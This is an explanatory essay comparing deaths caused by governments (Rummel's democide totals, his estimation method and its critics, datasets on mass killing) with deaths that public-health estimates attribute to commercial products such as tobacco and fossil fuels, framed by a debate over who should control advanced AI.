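# Deaths caused by states and by private firms, and what drives mass killing

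## What counts as harm, and what the comparison is for

Writers on government and business often claim that states have killed far more people than private firms have. They usually have in mind the massacres, prison camps and man-made famines of the twentieth century. How far the claim holds depends on the historical facts and on which deaths one counts. Historians use archives and witness reports to count the protesters a government has shot dead, while epidemiologists use statistical models to estimate how many people a company's cigarettes have killed.

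The claim matters in debates over who should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems come to do much of the work of soldiers, police and officials, whoever directs them could hold great power over everyone else. Some people who expect this would rather have companies control the systems, and they cite the death tolls of governments as a reason. Others reply that companies have killed fewer people because they have seldom had armies, so the tolls are a poor guide to how a company would act if it gained something like an army. To be useful in this debate, a comparison has to separate the effect of the type of organisation from the effect of how much power it held.

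### States, firms and the cases in between

In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. He meant that the state claims the right to decide which violence is lawful, and enforces that claim. Other people may still use violence, and officials may use it unjustly. A private firm, meaning a business that private persons own and run for profit, normally has no such right of its own. A shop's security guard may restrain a thief only as far as the law allows, and a firm has to go to court when a customer refuses to pay.

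People who compile data on killing need a test that is easier to apply. *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson 2026), from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, counts whichever party controls the capital as the government. In *Definition of Democide*, the American political scientist R. J. Rummel uses a broader definition that includes de facto rule, such as that of a rebel or warlord army over a population it has conquered.

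Some organisations combine features of states and firms. A state-owned firm is a business that a government owns or controls, such as the China National Tobacco Corporation, which sells cigarettes much as a private company would. A company-state was a chartered company that also held sovereign powers such as an army, courts and taxation. The best-known case is the English East India Company in Bengal. Rummel's examples of de facto rule are a party and armies, not companies, but taken literally, his clause would count the East India Company's killings as killings by a government. Deaths caused by these organisations need a separate column, because assigning them all to states would make firms look safer by definition, while assigning them all to firms would hide that the company was governing at the time.

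### Four kinds of death

The plainest kind of harm is deliberate killing, in which the killers intend their victims to die, as when the Nazi state gassed Jews. In deaths from coercion or deprivation, an organisation forces people into conditions that kill them or takes away what they need to live. These include the deaths of prisoners from cold and hunger on the way to Soviet labour camps, even though, as Rummel points out, the government lost their labour. Negligence covers deaths that an organisation did not want but could have prevented with reasonable care. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal. Products and pollutants also kill people without any accident, as when smokers die of lung cancer.

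Deaths on the border between coercion and negligence are the hardest to classify. Rummel treats as murder any death that a government causes through a knowingly reckless disregard for life, which he calls "practical intentionality". By that test, a famine is murder if officials withheld aid or knowingly made it worse. It may also be murder if they purposely let it continue and issued no public warning, and his example is the Ethiopian famines of the 1970s. The Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass killing for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, generally counts deaths only if the perpetrators set out to coerce a population and had reason to expect widespread death. That can include deaths from forced starvation and forced relocation, but not the unforeseen results of a bad farm policy.

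Rummel based his rule on an analogy with private murder, so it is fair to apply it to private actors too. A manufacturer that knew its product was lethal and hid the evidence would seem to show much the same disregard for life. One difference is that smokers chose to buy cigarettes, at least before they became addicted, whereas camp prisoners had no choice. But a child who breathes fumes from a smelter had no choice either. Datasets on killing don't help with this question because they include firms, if at all, only as armed groups or as accomplices of governments.

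### Definitions and thresholds

Rummel proposed the word democide as the public counterpart of murder. It means the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents acting under government policy or high command. The term covers deaths from torture, camps and deportations, and killings by death squads that a government tolerates. It also covers deaths from the indiscriminate bombing of cities, such as that of Hiroshima, and from the largely British food blockade of the Central Powers during and after the First World War. Rummel excludes soldiers who die in battle, civilians who die in attacks on military targets, and armed rioters. He also excludes convicts whom a state executes for crimes that other countries treat as capital too, unless the government invented the charge.

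The United Nations Convention of 1948 defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. These acts include measures to prevent births and the forcible transfer of children, so genocide can occur without any deaths. The Convention doesn't cover political groups, so researchers often pair genocide with politicide, the killing of people for their political opposition. The *Problem Set Codebook* (2018) covers both. It comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the United States government funds. The Task Force looks for a sustained policy that causes the deaths of a substantial portion of a group.

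Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020) object in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* that this means inferring intent from results, so the data leave out campaigns that peacekeepers cut short. Their category, targeted mass killing, requires intent to destroy a political, ethnic or religious group or to make it fear for its survival.

The general category of mass killing requires no proof of an intent to destroy. *Triggers for Mass Killing* (Valentino 2016) uses the Task Force's separate definition of state-sponsored mass killing, and the Early Warning Project has a version that also covers rebels and militias. The UCDP's category of one-sided violence is the broadest of those that set a minimum number of deaths.

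| Term | Source | Minimum | Whose killing counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democide | Rummel | None | Governments, including de facto ones, and killers whom they back |
| Genocide and politicide | Political Instability Task Force | No body count; six months' duration | Governing elites and their agents; either side in a civil war |
| Mass killing, state-sponsored | Valentino | 1,000 deaths in total, from the first year with at least 100 | States, within their own country |
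| Mass killing, intrastate | Early Warning Project | 1,000 deaths within one year or less | Any armed group, including state forces |
| One-sided violence | Pettersson | 25 deaths per actor in a calendar year | Governments and formally organised armed groups |
| Targeted mass killing | Butcher and colleagues | 25 deaths in a year | Formally organised armed forces, state or non-state |

Suppose an army shoots 60 unarmed villagers of one ethnic group every year for twenty years. Rummel would count all 1,200 deaths, and Pettersson would record one-sided violence in each year. Valentino would record nothing, because no year reaches the 100 deaths needed to start an episode. The Early Warning Project would also record nothing, because no year comes near 1,000 deaths. If the army did the same killing inside a prison, Pettersson would leave it out too, because the UCDP excludes extrajudicial killings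 in custody.

Valentino treats an episode as over once deaths stay below 100 a year for three consecutive years. He excludes the killing of foreigners in colonial wars and wars between states, which leaves out much of imperial history. In an earlier book he set the threshold at 50,000 deaths within five years, so "mass killing" can refer to events of very different sizes even within his own work. The Center for Systemic Peace publishes the Task Force's data for 1955 to 2018, but the Task Force stopped updating its list of genocides in 2010, so the lack of an entry after that year is not evidence that no genocide took place.

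The UCDP's figures tend to be low. Pettersson gives a low, a best and a high estimate for each actor and year, and the best estimate generally takes the lower number when reports conflict and none is clearly more reliable. Requirements about intent reduce the number of cases further. Butcher and colleagues considered every UCDP case of one-sided violence for their own dataset and accepted 28 per cent. Such choices help to explain why published totals differ so much. Rummel (1994), in *Death by Government*, estimates 169,202,000 murders. Anderton and Brauer (2019), in *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, conservatively put atrocity-related deaths since 1900 at about 100 million, and an estimate that Butcher and colleagues cite is more than 84 million.

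### Excess deaths and attributable deaths

Some of the largest death tolls are estimates of excess deaths rather than counts of bodies. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected without the event, and they are the usual measure for famines. Demographers estimate the expected number from death rates in earlier, normal years and subtract it from the deaths during the famine. The result depends on which years they treat as normal and on the quality of death registers, which famines tend to disrupt. It also doesn't show who is to blame, because it includes both people whom officials starved on purpose and people who died because the harvest failed.

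Attributable deaths are deaths that a statistical model assigns to an exposure such as smoking or polluted air. Researchers compare death rates among people with more and less of the exposure, adjust for other differences between them, and estimate what share of deaths the exposure accounts for. They usually can't identify which particular heart attacks dirty air caused. The model also doesn't divide responsibility among the company that sold the fuel, the driver who burnt it and the government that permitted it. Many attributable deaths come late in life, whereas massacres also kill children, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would often make products and pollutants look less deadly relative to massacres.

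### Measuring regimes and dominance

Two explanations of mass killing, regime type and dominance, need their own measures. Regime type describes how a country chooses and removes its rulers, on a scale from full democracy to full autocracy. Executive constraint describes how far courts, legislatures, parties or other bodies can block the ruler. A veto point is a person or body that can stop a decision by refusing it.

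The Polity project scores each independent state, for each year since 1800, from −10 for a fully institutionalised autocracy to +10 for a fully institutionalised democracy. The Task Force calls a country democratic if it scores above +5, quasi-democratic from +1 to +5, and autocratic at 0 or below. It considers the scores accurate to within two points, so a country at +5 and a country at +7 may not really differ. Polity's coders also grade constraint on the chief executive from one to seven, but that grade counts toward the overall score. A link between Polity scores and killing is therefore not enough to tell whether elections or constraints explain it.

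Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks country experts detailed questions and combines their answers in a statistical model. Its main indices run from 0 to 1, and it has separate indices for the constraints that courts and legislatures place on the executive. The Early Warning Project's *Data Dictionary* describes one V-Dem item, on political killings, for which a grade of 0 means that such killings are systematic and that top leaders typically incite and approve them. An index that includes an item like this already partly measures killing, so using it to predict killing would be partly circular.

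Dominance is power that no one else in the structure can check. Its two parts are concentrated control and coercive superiority. Concentrated control is command by one person or a small group whom no colleague or institution can overrule. A clear case is personalist rule, an autocracy in which one leader, rather than a party or the army, controls appointments, policy and the security services. Coercive superiority is an armed advantage so large that the intended victims cannot resist, retaliate or leave. A dictator who faces a strong rebel army may have concentrated control but not coercive superiority, while an elected government that sends troops against a poorly armed people on its frontier may have only coercive superiority.

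Polity and V-Dem scores for executive constraint roughly indicate how concentrated control is in a state. They cover only countries, so they don't measure the concentrated control that a founder may have over a company by holding most of its voting shares. Coercive superiority is harder to score. The Task Force grades rebel strength in five steps, from under 100 fighters to more than 15,000, and Valentino codes sharp falls in an opposition's military power, but neither measure shows whether unarmed people could escape.

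### Totals, rates and denominators

Even with agreed definitions, changing the unit used to measure harm can reverse the ranking of two organisations. In an invented example, the government of a state called Arvenia shot civilians, and a tobacco company called Corvex sold cigarettes that caused cancer.

| | Arvenia | Corvex |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in total | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Years in existence | 10 | 60 |
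| Deaths per year | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| People governed or employed | 50 million | 20,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people governed or employed | 2 | 7,500 |

Corvex killed more people in total, but Arvenia killed four times as many per year. Dividing the deaths Arvenia caused by the number of people it governed, and those Corvex caused by its number of employees, gives Corvex an absurdly higher rate, because the company's victims were its customers, not its staff. If Corvex had 100 million customers over its lifetime, it killed 1.5 of every 1,000, which is a lower rate than Arvenia's. Deaths per person governed measure the danger of living under a government, while deaths per employee measure how much harm an organisation does for its size. To match the per-employee figure, Arvenia's total would have to be divided by its number of soldiers and officials.

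The world has about 200 states and many millions of firms, so firms could kill more people in total than states do even if the average firm were far less dangerous than the average state. The most useful figure for deciding whether a state or a firm should hold a particular power would be deaths per year among organisations with similar means of coercion. Few firms have ever had means comparable to a state's, so the company-states matter more to the comparison than their small number suggests.

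## The case that governments are the main killers

Writers who regard governments as the main killers of modern times usually rely on Rummel, who estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. His *20th Century Democide* lists fifteen regimes that each killed a million people or more. Together they killed over 151 million, almost four times the 38.5 million battle deaths he gives for all international and civil wars of the period.

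The battle dead strengthen the case too, because governments fought most of those wars. Adding them brings the total to over 203 million. That total implies about 34 million battle deaths, the figure Rummel used in later work, instead of 38.5 million. With either figure, governments murdered between four and five people for every one who died in combat. Even so, Rummel observes that most democides happen under the cover of war or revolution, or in the aftermath.

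The killing extended beyond a few dictatorships. In *The Social Field of Democide*, Rummel identified 432 state regimes between 1900 and 1987. He counted a new regime whenever a country changed the way its rulers held power, so Germany had three from the Kaiser to Hitler. He found evidence of democide by 141 of them, close to a third, including some elected governments. Among regimes that killed fewer than a million people, he ranked Britain in the worst five, mainly because of its food blockade in the First World War and its bombing of German cities in the Second.

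Governments also killed on a large scale before 1900. In *Statistics of Pre-20th Century Democide*, Rummel estimates 89 million to 260 million deaths, with a middle figure of 133 million, which he thinks is only a small part of the real total. A defender of the view can add that no firm without its own army has shot, gassed or deliberately starved people in such numbers.

### How Rummel built his totals

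Rummel worked from published estimates and did not count victims from archives. He recorded almost 8,200 estimates of war deaths, massacres and related events from over a thousand sources, and made over 4,200 consolidations and calculations. He published his tables, which have more than 18,100 rows, so that other researchers could check and correct his work.

For each regime, he divided the killing into parts, such as summary executions, prison deaths and disappearances. He looked for the lowest and highest published figures for each part, deliberately using sources both friendly and hostile to the government. He ignored only figures he thought impossible or absurd, such as a Khmer Rouge leader's claim that just 30,000 Cambodians had died from deprivation under the regime. He then added up the low figures to get the regime's low total and the high figures to get its high total. For example,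 if published estimates ran from 1,000 to 5,000 for executions and from 2,000 to 20,000 for camp deaths, the regime's range would be 3,000 to 25,000.

This method assumes that errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. A single low estimate may be too high, but the sum of all the lowest estimates for a regime is very unlikely to exceed the true toll. The resulting range is very wide. For Communist China, the low total is 5,999,000 deaths and the high total is 102,671,000.

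The middle figures, which people usually quote, depend much more on judgement. Rummel chose each one after reading about the events, weighing the estimates and considering what specialists on the country thought. For the Khmer Rouge, he settled on 2 million deaths within a range of 600,000 to 3 million, and he described the middle value as a subjective probability. His figure for Communist China, 35,236,000, looks exact only because he added up many rough numbers. He wanted to round it to 35 million but feared the text would then not match his tables.

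He wrote that readers should regard his totals "as, with little doubt, wrong!" He would have been amazed if later research had come within 10 per cent of them. He pointed out that even for the Holocaust, the best estimates still differed by 41 per cent after scholars had spent 45 years studying surviving Nazi records and witness reports.

Rummel also considered whether unreported killings could change the result. His data include four regimes that killed over 10 million people and only four that killed fewer than 1,000, probably because small massacres are easier to hide. He used two statistical models to estimate how many smaller cases were missing, and they added only 200,000 to 400,000 deaths to his total of 169 million. Small, hidden killings are therefore a minor source of error compared with uncertainty about the largest cases.

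The figures for earlier centuries are much weaker. Rummel mostly collected them while researching the twentieth century. He guessed that colonial forced labour killed at least 10 million people, and defended the guess by showing that it implied only about 4,700 deaths a year for each of seven colonial powers. To suggest how much killing had gone unrecorded, he applied the twentieth century's death rate to the estimated populations of earlier centuries. This assumes that rulers in antiquity killed at the modern rate, so it isn't evidence that they did. His tables for this period also include slavery, in which private traders and planters did much of the harm.

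### The largest cases

The table gives the middle estimates for the five regimes with the highest totals, and for the Khmer Rouge, who killed the largest share of a population. Each yearly average is the total divided by the number of calendar years.

| Regime | Years | Deaths, in millions | Average per year, in millions | Share of the 169 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1917–1987 | 61.9 | 0.9 | 37% |
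| Communist China, without the famine | 1949–1987 | 35.2 | 0.9 | 21% |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | 20.9 | 1.6 | 12% |
| Nationalist China | 1928–1949 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Japan | 1936–1945 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 4% |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | 1975–1978 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1% |

The Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for 70 per cent of all the deaths. The claim that governments in general are the main killers therefore depends heavily on evidence about these three, and an error in the Soviet figure matters more than errors in a hundred smaller cases. About two-thirds of the 432 regimes have no recorded democide, so readers can learn little from the total about how dangerous a typical government is.

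Ranking regimes by their rate of killing instead of the total killed changes the order. Nazi Germany killed, on average, almost twice as many people per year as the Soviet Union or Communist China. By Rummel's figures, the Khmer Rouge killed over 31 per cent of Cambodia's people in less than four years. No other regime that killed a million people came close to that rate.

### From 169 million to 262 million

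Some writers cite 262 million deaths for the whole century. Rummel reached that total in three steps, and the last two were by far the largest.

| Step | Added, in millions | New total, in millions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate for 1900–1987 | – | 169 | Published estimates for each regime |
| Extension to 1999 | 5 | 174 | Later killings |
| China's famine | 38 | 212 | A biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday |
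| European colonies | 50 | 262 | Rummel's extrapolation, prompted by the Congo Free State |

Rummel had always left China's great famine of 1958 to 1962 out of his democide totals. He believed that Mao's policies had caused it, but that officials had misled Mao about the harvests and that Mao changed course once he learned the truth. Rummel (2005), in *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China*, credits two books with changing his mind, Chang's family memoir *Wild Swans* and the biography *Mao: The Unknown Story*. He now accepted that Mao had known about the famine from the beginning and had not cared, which made the deaths intentional under Rummel's definition. He announced the change in a mass email, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted part of it in *Democide* (2005).

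In making the change, he counted the famine as murder and also replaced his own estimate of its toll, 27 million, with Chang and Halliday's 38 million. If he had done only the first, the final total would have been 251 million. Both decisions rely on one biography, and many specialists on China have criticised its use of sources. Someone who thinks that Mao's government was reckless but did not intend the deaths could still count them under the test of "practical intentionality", so including the 38 million doesn't depend entirely on what Mao knew and when.

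The colonial addition is less well supported. Rummel had previously counted 870,000 colonial deaths, and in 2005 he added 50 million after studying the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private possession. He put the Congo's toll at 10 million. He based the other 40 million on a broad judgement that forced labour must have killed people throughout colonial Africa and Asia, rather than building it from low and high estimates for each colony, as he had for other regimes.

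Even the figure of 10 million for the Congo is doubtful as part of a twentieth-century total. Published estimates run from 3 million deaths to a fall in population of more than 21 million. The 10 million matches an estimate for 1885 to 1920, so some of those people died before 1900. A fall in population also includes deaths from disease and children who were never born. Private companies with concessions from Leopold did part of the killing, so at least some of these deaths should count as mixed cases. In his last book, Rummel raised his total for the century again, to over 272 million.

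The estimate of 169 million is the better starting point for comparing states and firms because it has a published method and a range, which the later additions lack.

### What the critics found

The political scientist Barbara Harff, who compiles data on genocide, reviewed Rummel's *Death by Government* in 1996. She objected that its numbers were almost always skewed towards the highest guesses, and thought a narrower concept, such as genocide or state terrorism, would have produced more useful data. She gave the Holocaust as an example, counting about 5.5 million victims of genocide, including Jews and Roma. Rummel's total for Nazi democide is 20.9 million because it also covers groups such as Soviet prisoners of war whom the Germans starved.

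His published ranges only partly support her objection. His middle estimate for Communist China is 35 million, well below the range's midpoint of 54 million. His middle estimate for all states combined is also well below the midpoint. Cambodia is the only case where his estimate is above the midpoint, and it is only slightly above. But if the high end of a range comes from worthless sources, an estimate below the midpoint may still be much too high.

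In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), the historian Tomislav Dulić examined the estimates behind the figure of 1,072,000 murders by the communist government of Yugoslavia. He found them unreliable because they consisted largely of hearsay and unscholarly claims, many from highly biased authors. One of these authors had served in the foreign ministry of the fascist state that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. Dulić also used demographic research on Yugoslavia to examine how such sources had affected the middle figures.

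Bias of this kind is a particular danger in estimates for Yugoslavia, where several forces were killing civilians at the same time. Rummel's *Statistics of Yugoslavia's Democide* estimates that the Croatian side alone may have murdered some 655,000 people, most of them Serbs. A writer who sympathised with that side had a motive to play down its crimes and inflate those of Tito's communists. Taking the lowest and highest figures from both sides corrects for bias only if both have published estimates of the same events. If only one side has, even the lowest estimate may be too high.

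Rummel had partly answered this point in advance. He admitted that his references included works that no self-respecting scholar would normally list, but said he used them to find the extremes and did not believe they were objective. When Dulić's article appeared, Rummel denied that a study of one country had wider implications. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) answered that his study did, because it had tested Rummel's method. He added that Rummel had avoided the central question of how to judge sources.

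Removing Yugoslavia from Rummel's total of 169 million deaths would lower it by only 0.6 per cent. But he used the same method for the Soviet figure, which is almost sixty times as large as the Yugoslav one. He attributes almost 40 million deaths to the Soviet forced-labour camps, close to a quarter of his whole total. In the late 1980s, Russian researchers published figures from Soviet records that showed far fewer prisoners than earlier writers had assumed, and historians have widely accepted their numbers. If the true Soviet toll were a third of Rummel's estimate, his total for all governments would fall to about 128 million.

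Harff's judgement was milder in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017). She now thought it impossible to collect unimpeachable data on killing for the whole world, and said the best anyone could do was to seek advice on missing cases and report ranges, as Rummel had done. She had become more critical of country experts who attacked global datasets, since case studies were often scarce or dubious themselves. For Cambodia, she had used estimates of 1.9 million to 3 million deaths, but she lowered them after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 million to 1.3 million.

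She still doubted his theory that power causes democide, but she concluded from the data that totalitarian and some authoritarian states were undoubtedly guilty. Her conclusion is fair, because the evidence is good enough to show that some governments killed tens of millions of people, though not to support a precise total.

### How much survives with the low estimates

Rummel's low estimates add up to about 72 million people murdered by states between 1900 and 1987. That is 42 per cent of his middle figure, but still about twice the number of battle deaths. His high estimates add up to about 341 million. China accounts for over a third of the gap between the two totals, so better evidence about China would narrow the range more than better evidence about small massacres.

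The low total is probably too low, because it is correct only if the smallest published figure is right in every case. It is roughly in line with the other scholars' totals of over 84 million and about 100 million, although those use different definitions and periods. Even someone who distrusts Rummel's judgement entirely can safely say that governments deliberately killed several tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and probably more than 70 million.

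### Governments and armed groups since 1989

The original count ends in 1987, and the UCDP's annual figures for one-sided violence begin in 1989. In some years since then, non-state armed groups have killed more civilians than governments have, as in 2014 and 2015, because Islamic State and Boko Haram killed so many. But the largest episode in the series by far is the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which the government's army and allied militias killed hundreds of thousands of Tutsi. The ranking of governments and non-state groups therefore depends on whether one totals deaths over the whole period or compares them in a typical year.

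The UCDP also excludes killings in custody, which understates governments' share of killings because they hold most of the world's prisoners. The Targeted Mass Killing dataset covers both state and non-state killers, but its threshold is so low that simply counting episodes would give a small massacre the same weight as the genocide in Rwanda.

Few of these groups resemble private firms. At its height, Islamic State taxed several million people and ran courts and a police force, so under Rummel's definition it would be a de facto government in the territory it controlled. Harff also found the category of government too narrow, because non-governmental groups in Sudan and the eastern Congo committed genocide with a government's implicit approval. Killing by armed groups weakens the claim that only recognised governments commit massacres, but it is weak evidence of how ordinary companies behave.

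### Why states can kill on this scale

Governments can kill millions of people because they have soldiers, tax collectors and prisons, which ordinary firms lack. But most governments have these resources, and most of the regimes Rummel studied have no recorded democide, so the resources don't explain why some governments kill on this scale.

A government that decides to kill already employs people who can do it. Its soldiers, police officers and prison guards are armed and trained to obey orders. It can conscript more people and use services it built for other purposes. Nazi Germany's state railway, for instance, carried Jews to the death camps while also running the country's ordinary trains. A company that wanted to kill on this scale would have to recruit and arm its own force, and any recruit could report the plan to the police.

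Because governments collect taxes, their killing doesn't have to pay for itself. A firm that destroyed its workforce would lose income, and its lenders and shareholders could withdraw their money. A government can bear such losses for years and can also seize its victims' property.

Killers who target a particular group have to find its members, and government records make this easier. In the Netherlands, the population register included each person's religion, and the German occupiers used such records to round up Jews. In Rwanda, identity cards stated whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi, and in 1994 militiamen at roadblocks checked the cards and killed people identified as Tutsi. A large company may now hold more detailed records about its customers than those governments had, but it can't normally stop people at roadblocks to check who they are.

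Governments can keep victims from escaping by controlling movement. During the famine of 1933, the Soviet leadership ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. Workers can usually leave a dangerous employer, even if poverty makes the choice hard. When employers have been able to stop workers from leaving, it has often been because a government helped, for example by enforcing slavery or returning people who ran away.

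A government can also hide what it is doing. According to Rummel, British ministers in the Second World War told the House of Commons that the bombing of German cities was aimed at military targets, when the general policy was to attack working men's homes. He says censorship and control of journalists also kept the public from learning the facts about colonial massacres by democracies. Companies hide harm too, but they can't lawfully censor a newspaper or imprison a reporter.

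The last advantage is immunity from the courts. A government appoints the prosecutors, and in a dictatorship it usually controls the judges too. It can also change the law afterwards. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Hitler had dozens of rivals and former allies murdered without trial. On 3 July, his cabinet passed a one-sentence law declaring the killings legal as self-defence by the state. A company whose directors ordered a murder would need a government's help to get the same protection.

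## The case that private firms kill on a similar scale

Private firms rarely kill through violence, so the case that they kill as many people as governments do comes from public health, where researchers count deaths from products, workplaces and emissions. *Is the commercial determinants conversation confined to the health sciences?* suggests that the combined effects of commercial activity are arguably the greatest threat to human health this century.

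### The public-health argument

The best-known global estimate comes from *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health*, by Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, in the medical journal *The Lancet* (2023). They attribute 19 million deaths a year, or 34 per cent of all deaths, to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. Adding 1.2 million deaths from harmful business practices brings their total to about 20 million. Using higher published estimates for some of the products, they reach 33 million, or 58 per cent.

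In their account, firms can sell harmful goods cheaply because other people bear many of the consequences, such as smokers' hospital bills or the illnesses of people who live near a busy road. The firms use the profits to pay for lobbying, advertising and favourable research, which help them prevent or weaken regulation. They don't claim that managers want their customers to die. Gilmore and colleagues give the example of ExxonMobil's forerunners, which patented low-emission vehicles as early as 1963 but dropped the work because they feared it would reduce demand for oil.

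They also acknowledge that companies make goods that people need, and that governments often enable the harm. They count state-owned firms as commercial entities, so some of the 19 million deaths come from cigarettes and fuel that governments sell. Mialon (2020), in *An overview of the commercial determinants of health*, includes global forces such as market-driven economies among the causes. Broader definitions make it harder to say which deaths a particular firm caused.

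The European office of the World Health Organization (WHO) published a similar count for its region, which stretches from Iceland to Central Asia. The table shows estimates for 2021 from *Commercial Determinants of Noncommunicable Diseases in the WHO European Region* (Eckhardt, 2024) and combines the four food items.

| Cause | Deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1,151,575 | 10.4% |
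| Fossil fuels (ozone and particulate pollution) | 578,908 | 5.2% |
| Alcohol | 426,857 | 3.8% |
| Processed meat, salt, sugary drinks and trans fats | 391,139 | 3.5% |
| Risks at work | 174,732 | 1.6% |
| Total | 2,723,211 | 24.5% |

When the report came out, WHO's regional director said that four industries "kill at least 7,000 people in our region every day", according to DW's *WHO says these industries kill 2.7 million a year in Europe* (2024). Excluding deaths from workplace risks, which occur in every industry, the table gives about 6,980 a day, so his figure was roughly right. But these are attributable deaths, and what the figure means depends on how researchers calculate them.

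### How the attributable fraction works

To calculate how many deaths from a disease are attributable to an exposure, researchers multiply the total deaths from the disease by the attributable fraction, the share that would not have happened without the exposure. WHO defines this fraction for alcohol as the proportion of a health outcome that would disappear if people stopped drinking, according to Our World in Data's *alcohol attributable fraction of mortality* (2026).

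The simplest version needs two numbers. The share of the population with the exposure is p. The relative risk, RR, is the death rate of exposed people divided by the death rate of everyone else. The formula is:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Suppose that 20 per cent of people smoke and that smokers are 2.5 times as likely as others to die of heart disease. Then p is 0.2, RR is 2.5, and p(RR − 1) is 0.3. The fraction is 0.3 divided by 1.3, or about 23 per cent. If heart disease kills 100,000 people in this population, the formula attributes about 23,000 of the deaths to smoking.

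A town of 100,000 people shows where the formula comes from. In one year, heart disease kills 1 per cent of the 80,000 non-smokers, which is 800 people, and 2.5 per cent of the 20,000 smokers, which is 500 people. If nobody had smoked, 1 per cent of the town would have died, or 1,000 people instead of 1,300. The 300 extra deaths are 23 per cent of the total. All 300 were smokers, but nobody can tell which of the 500 dead smokers they were.

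The result is sensitive to the relative risk. If it were 2 instead of 2.5, smoking would account for about 17,000 of the 100,000 deaths, and if it were 3, about 29,000. The relative risk must also measure only the harm that smoking causes. If smokers are poorer than other people and poverty itself causes heart disease, a simple comparison of death rates counts some of the harm from poverty as harm from smoking. Researchers try to adjust for such differences, which is easier for smoking than for diet because people recall whether they smoke more accurately than how much salt they eat.

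### Why the fractions can't be added

Many deaths have several causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented the death. In a 1979 study, Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman compared American insulation workers, who handled asbestos, with other men. Among men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, lung cancer killed about 11 in every 100,000 a year. The rate was about 58 for men who only worked with asbestos, 123 for men who only smoked, and 602 for men who did both.

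If the men in the last group had never smoked, their rate would have been 58 instead of 602, so smoking accounts for 90 per cent of their deaths. If they had smoked but never handled asbestos, their rate would have been 123, so asbestos accounts for 80 per cent. Each share is correct on its own, but together they add up to 170 per cent because most of the deaths are counted in both.

Estimates for the whole world have the same problem. Many of the figures in this field come from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which the University of Washington coordinates. Its 2023 edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, measures harm in healthy years of life lost to death or disability. It attributes 28.9 per cent of these years to behaviour such as smoking, 18.1 per cent to bodily conditions such as high blood pressure, and 16.0 per cent to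 the environment and work. These add up to 63.0 per cent, but the estimate for all the risks combined is 45.5 per cent because the categories overlap. Some of the overlap comes from chains of causes, as when a salty diet raises a person's blood pressure, which then causes a stroke.

Gilmore and colleagues reached 33 million by adding separate estimates for tobacco, diet, alcohol and air pollution, and the European total is also a sum of its rows. Both totals therefore count some deaths twice. They also leave out some products, such as lead and prescription opioids. With errors in both directions, the true total could be higher or lower.

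### Current estimates

The evidence is strongest for tobacco, which kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke, according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). Even for tobacco, estimates have changed a good deal. *Instability of Global Burden of Disease Estimates of Deaths and Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Zavalis, Pezzullo and Ioannidis, 2026) compared eight editions of the GBD study and found that the estimate of deaths from smoking rose from 5.7 million in the 2010 edition to 7.7 million in the 2019 edition, then fell to 6.2 million.

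Dietary estimates are much less stable. Across the editions, deaths from sugary drinks range from 23,000 to 300,000 a year, and deaths from red meat from 25,000 to 896,000. Zavalis and colleagues think that changes in methods and data explain most of this, because estimates for the same year also change when researchers recalculate them. Gilmore and colleagues put deaths from all dietary risks at 11 million in their higher estimate, but the total fell to 7.9 million in the 2019 edition. The total also includes deaths from eating too few vegetables and whole grains, which are hard to blame on any product. Food makes up only about a seventh of the European total, so leaving it out would not change that result much.

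WHO's *Alcohol* (2024) attributes 2.6 million deaths in 2019 to alcohol. WHO's estimates are usually higher than the GBD study's, partly because they include more diseases. For the European region, WHO attributes 8.8 per cent of all deaths to alcohol, more than twice the share in the table. Some of the people who died drank home-made alcohol that no company sold.

Published estimates of deaths from fossil fuels differ by a factor of about four. The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, attributed 2.52 million deaths to outdoor air pollution from fossil fuels in its *2025 report*. Press accounts of the 2026 edition differ slightly. Gândul's *Raportul Lancet Countdown 2026* gives an average of 2.78 million a year since 2016, and Estado de Minas' *Aquecimento global põe a saúde sob pressão* (2026) gives 2.73 million a year. Gilmore and colleagues cite an estimate of over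 10 million. The estimates depend on how much of the pollution researchers trace to fossil fuels and how steeply they think the risk rises with dirtier air.

WHO's *air quality* puts deaths from all air pollution at almost 7 million a year, but that includes deaths from household stove smoke. Gândul reports at least 2 million deaths in 2023 from solid fuels burnt at home. Much of that fuel is wood or dung, so energy companies are not responsible for all 7 million deaths.

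Fossil fuels also kill people by warming the climate. Estado de Minas reports that heat killed an average of 540,800 people a year between 2016 and 2023, and attributes 68 per cent of those deaths to climate change. That is about 370,000 deaths a year, though farming and deforestation also contribute to the warming.

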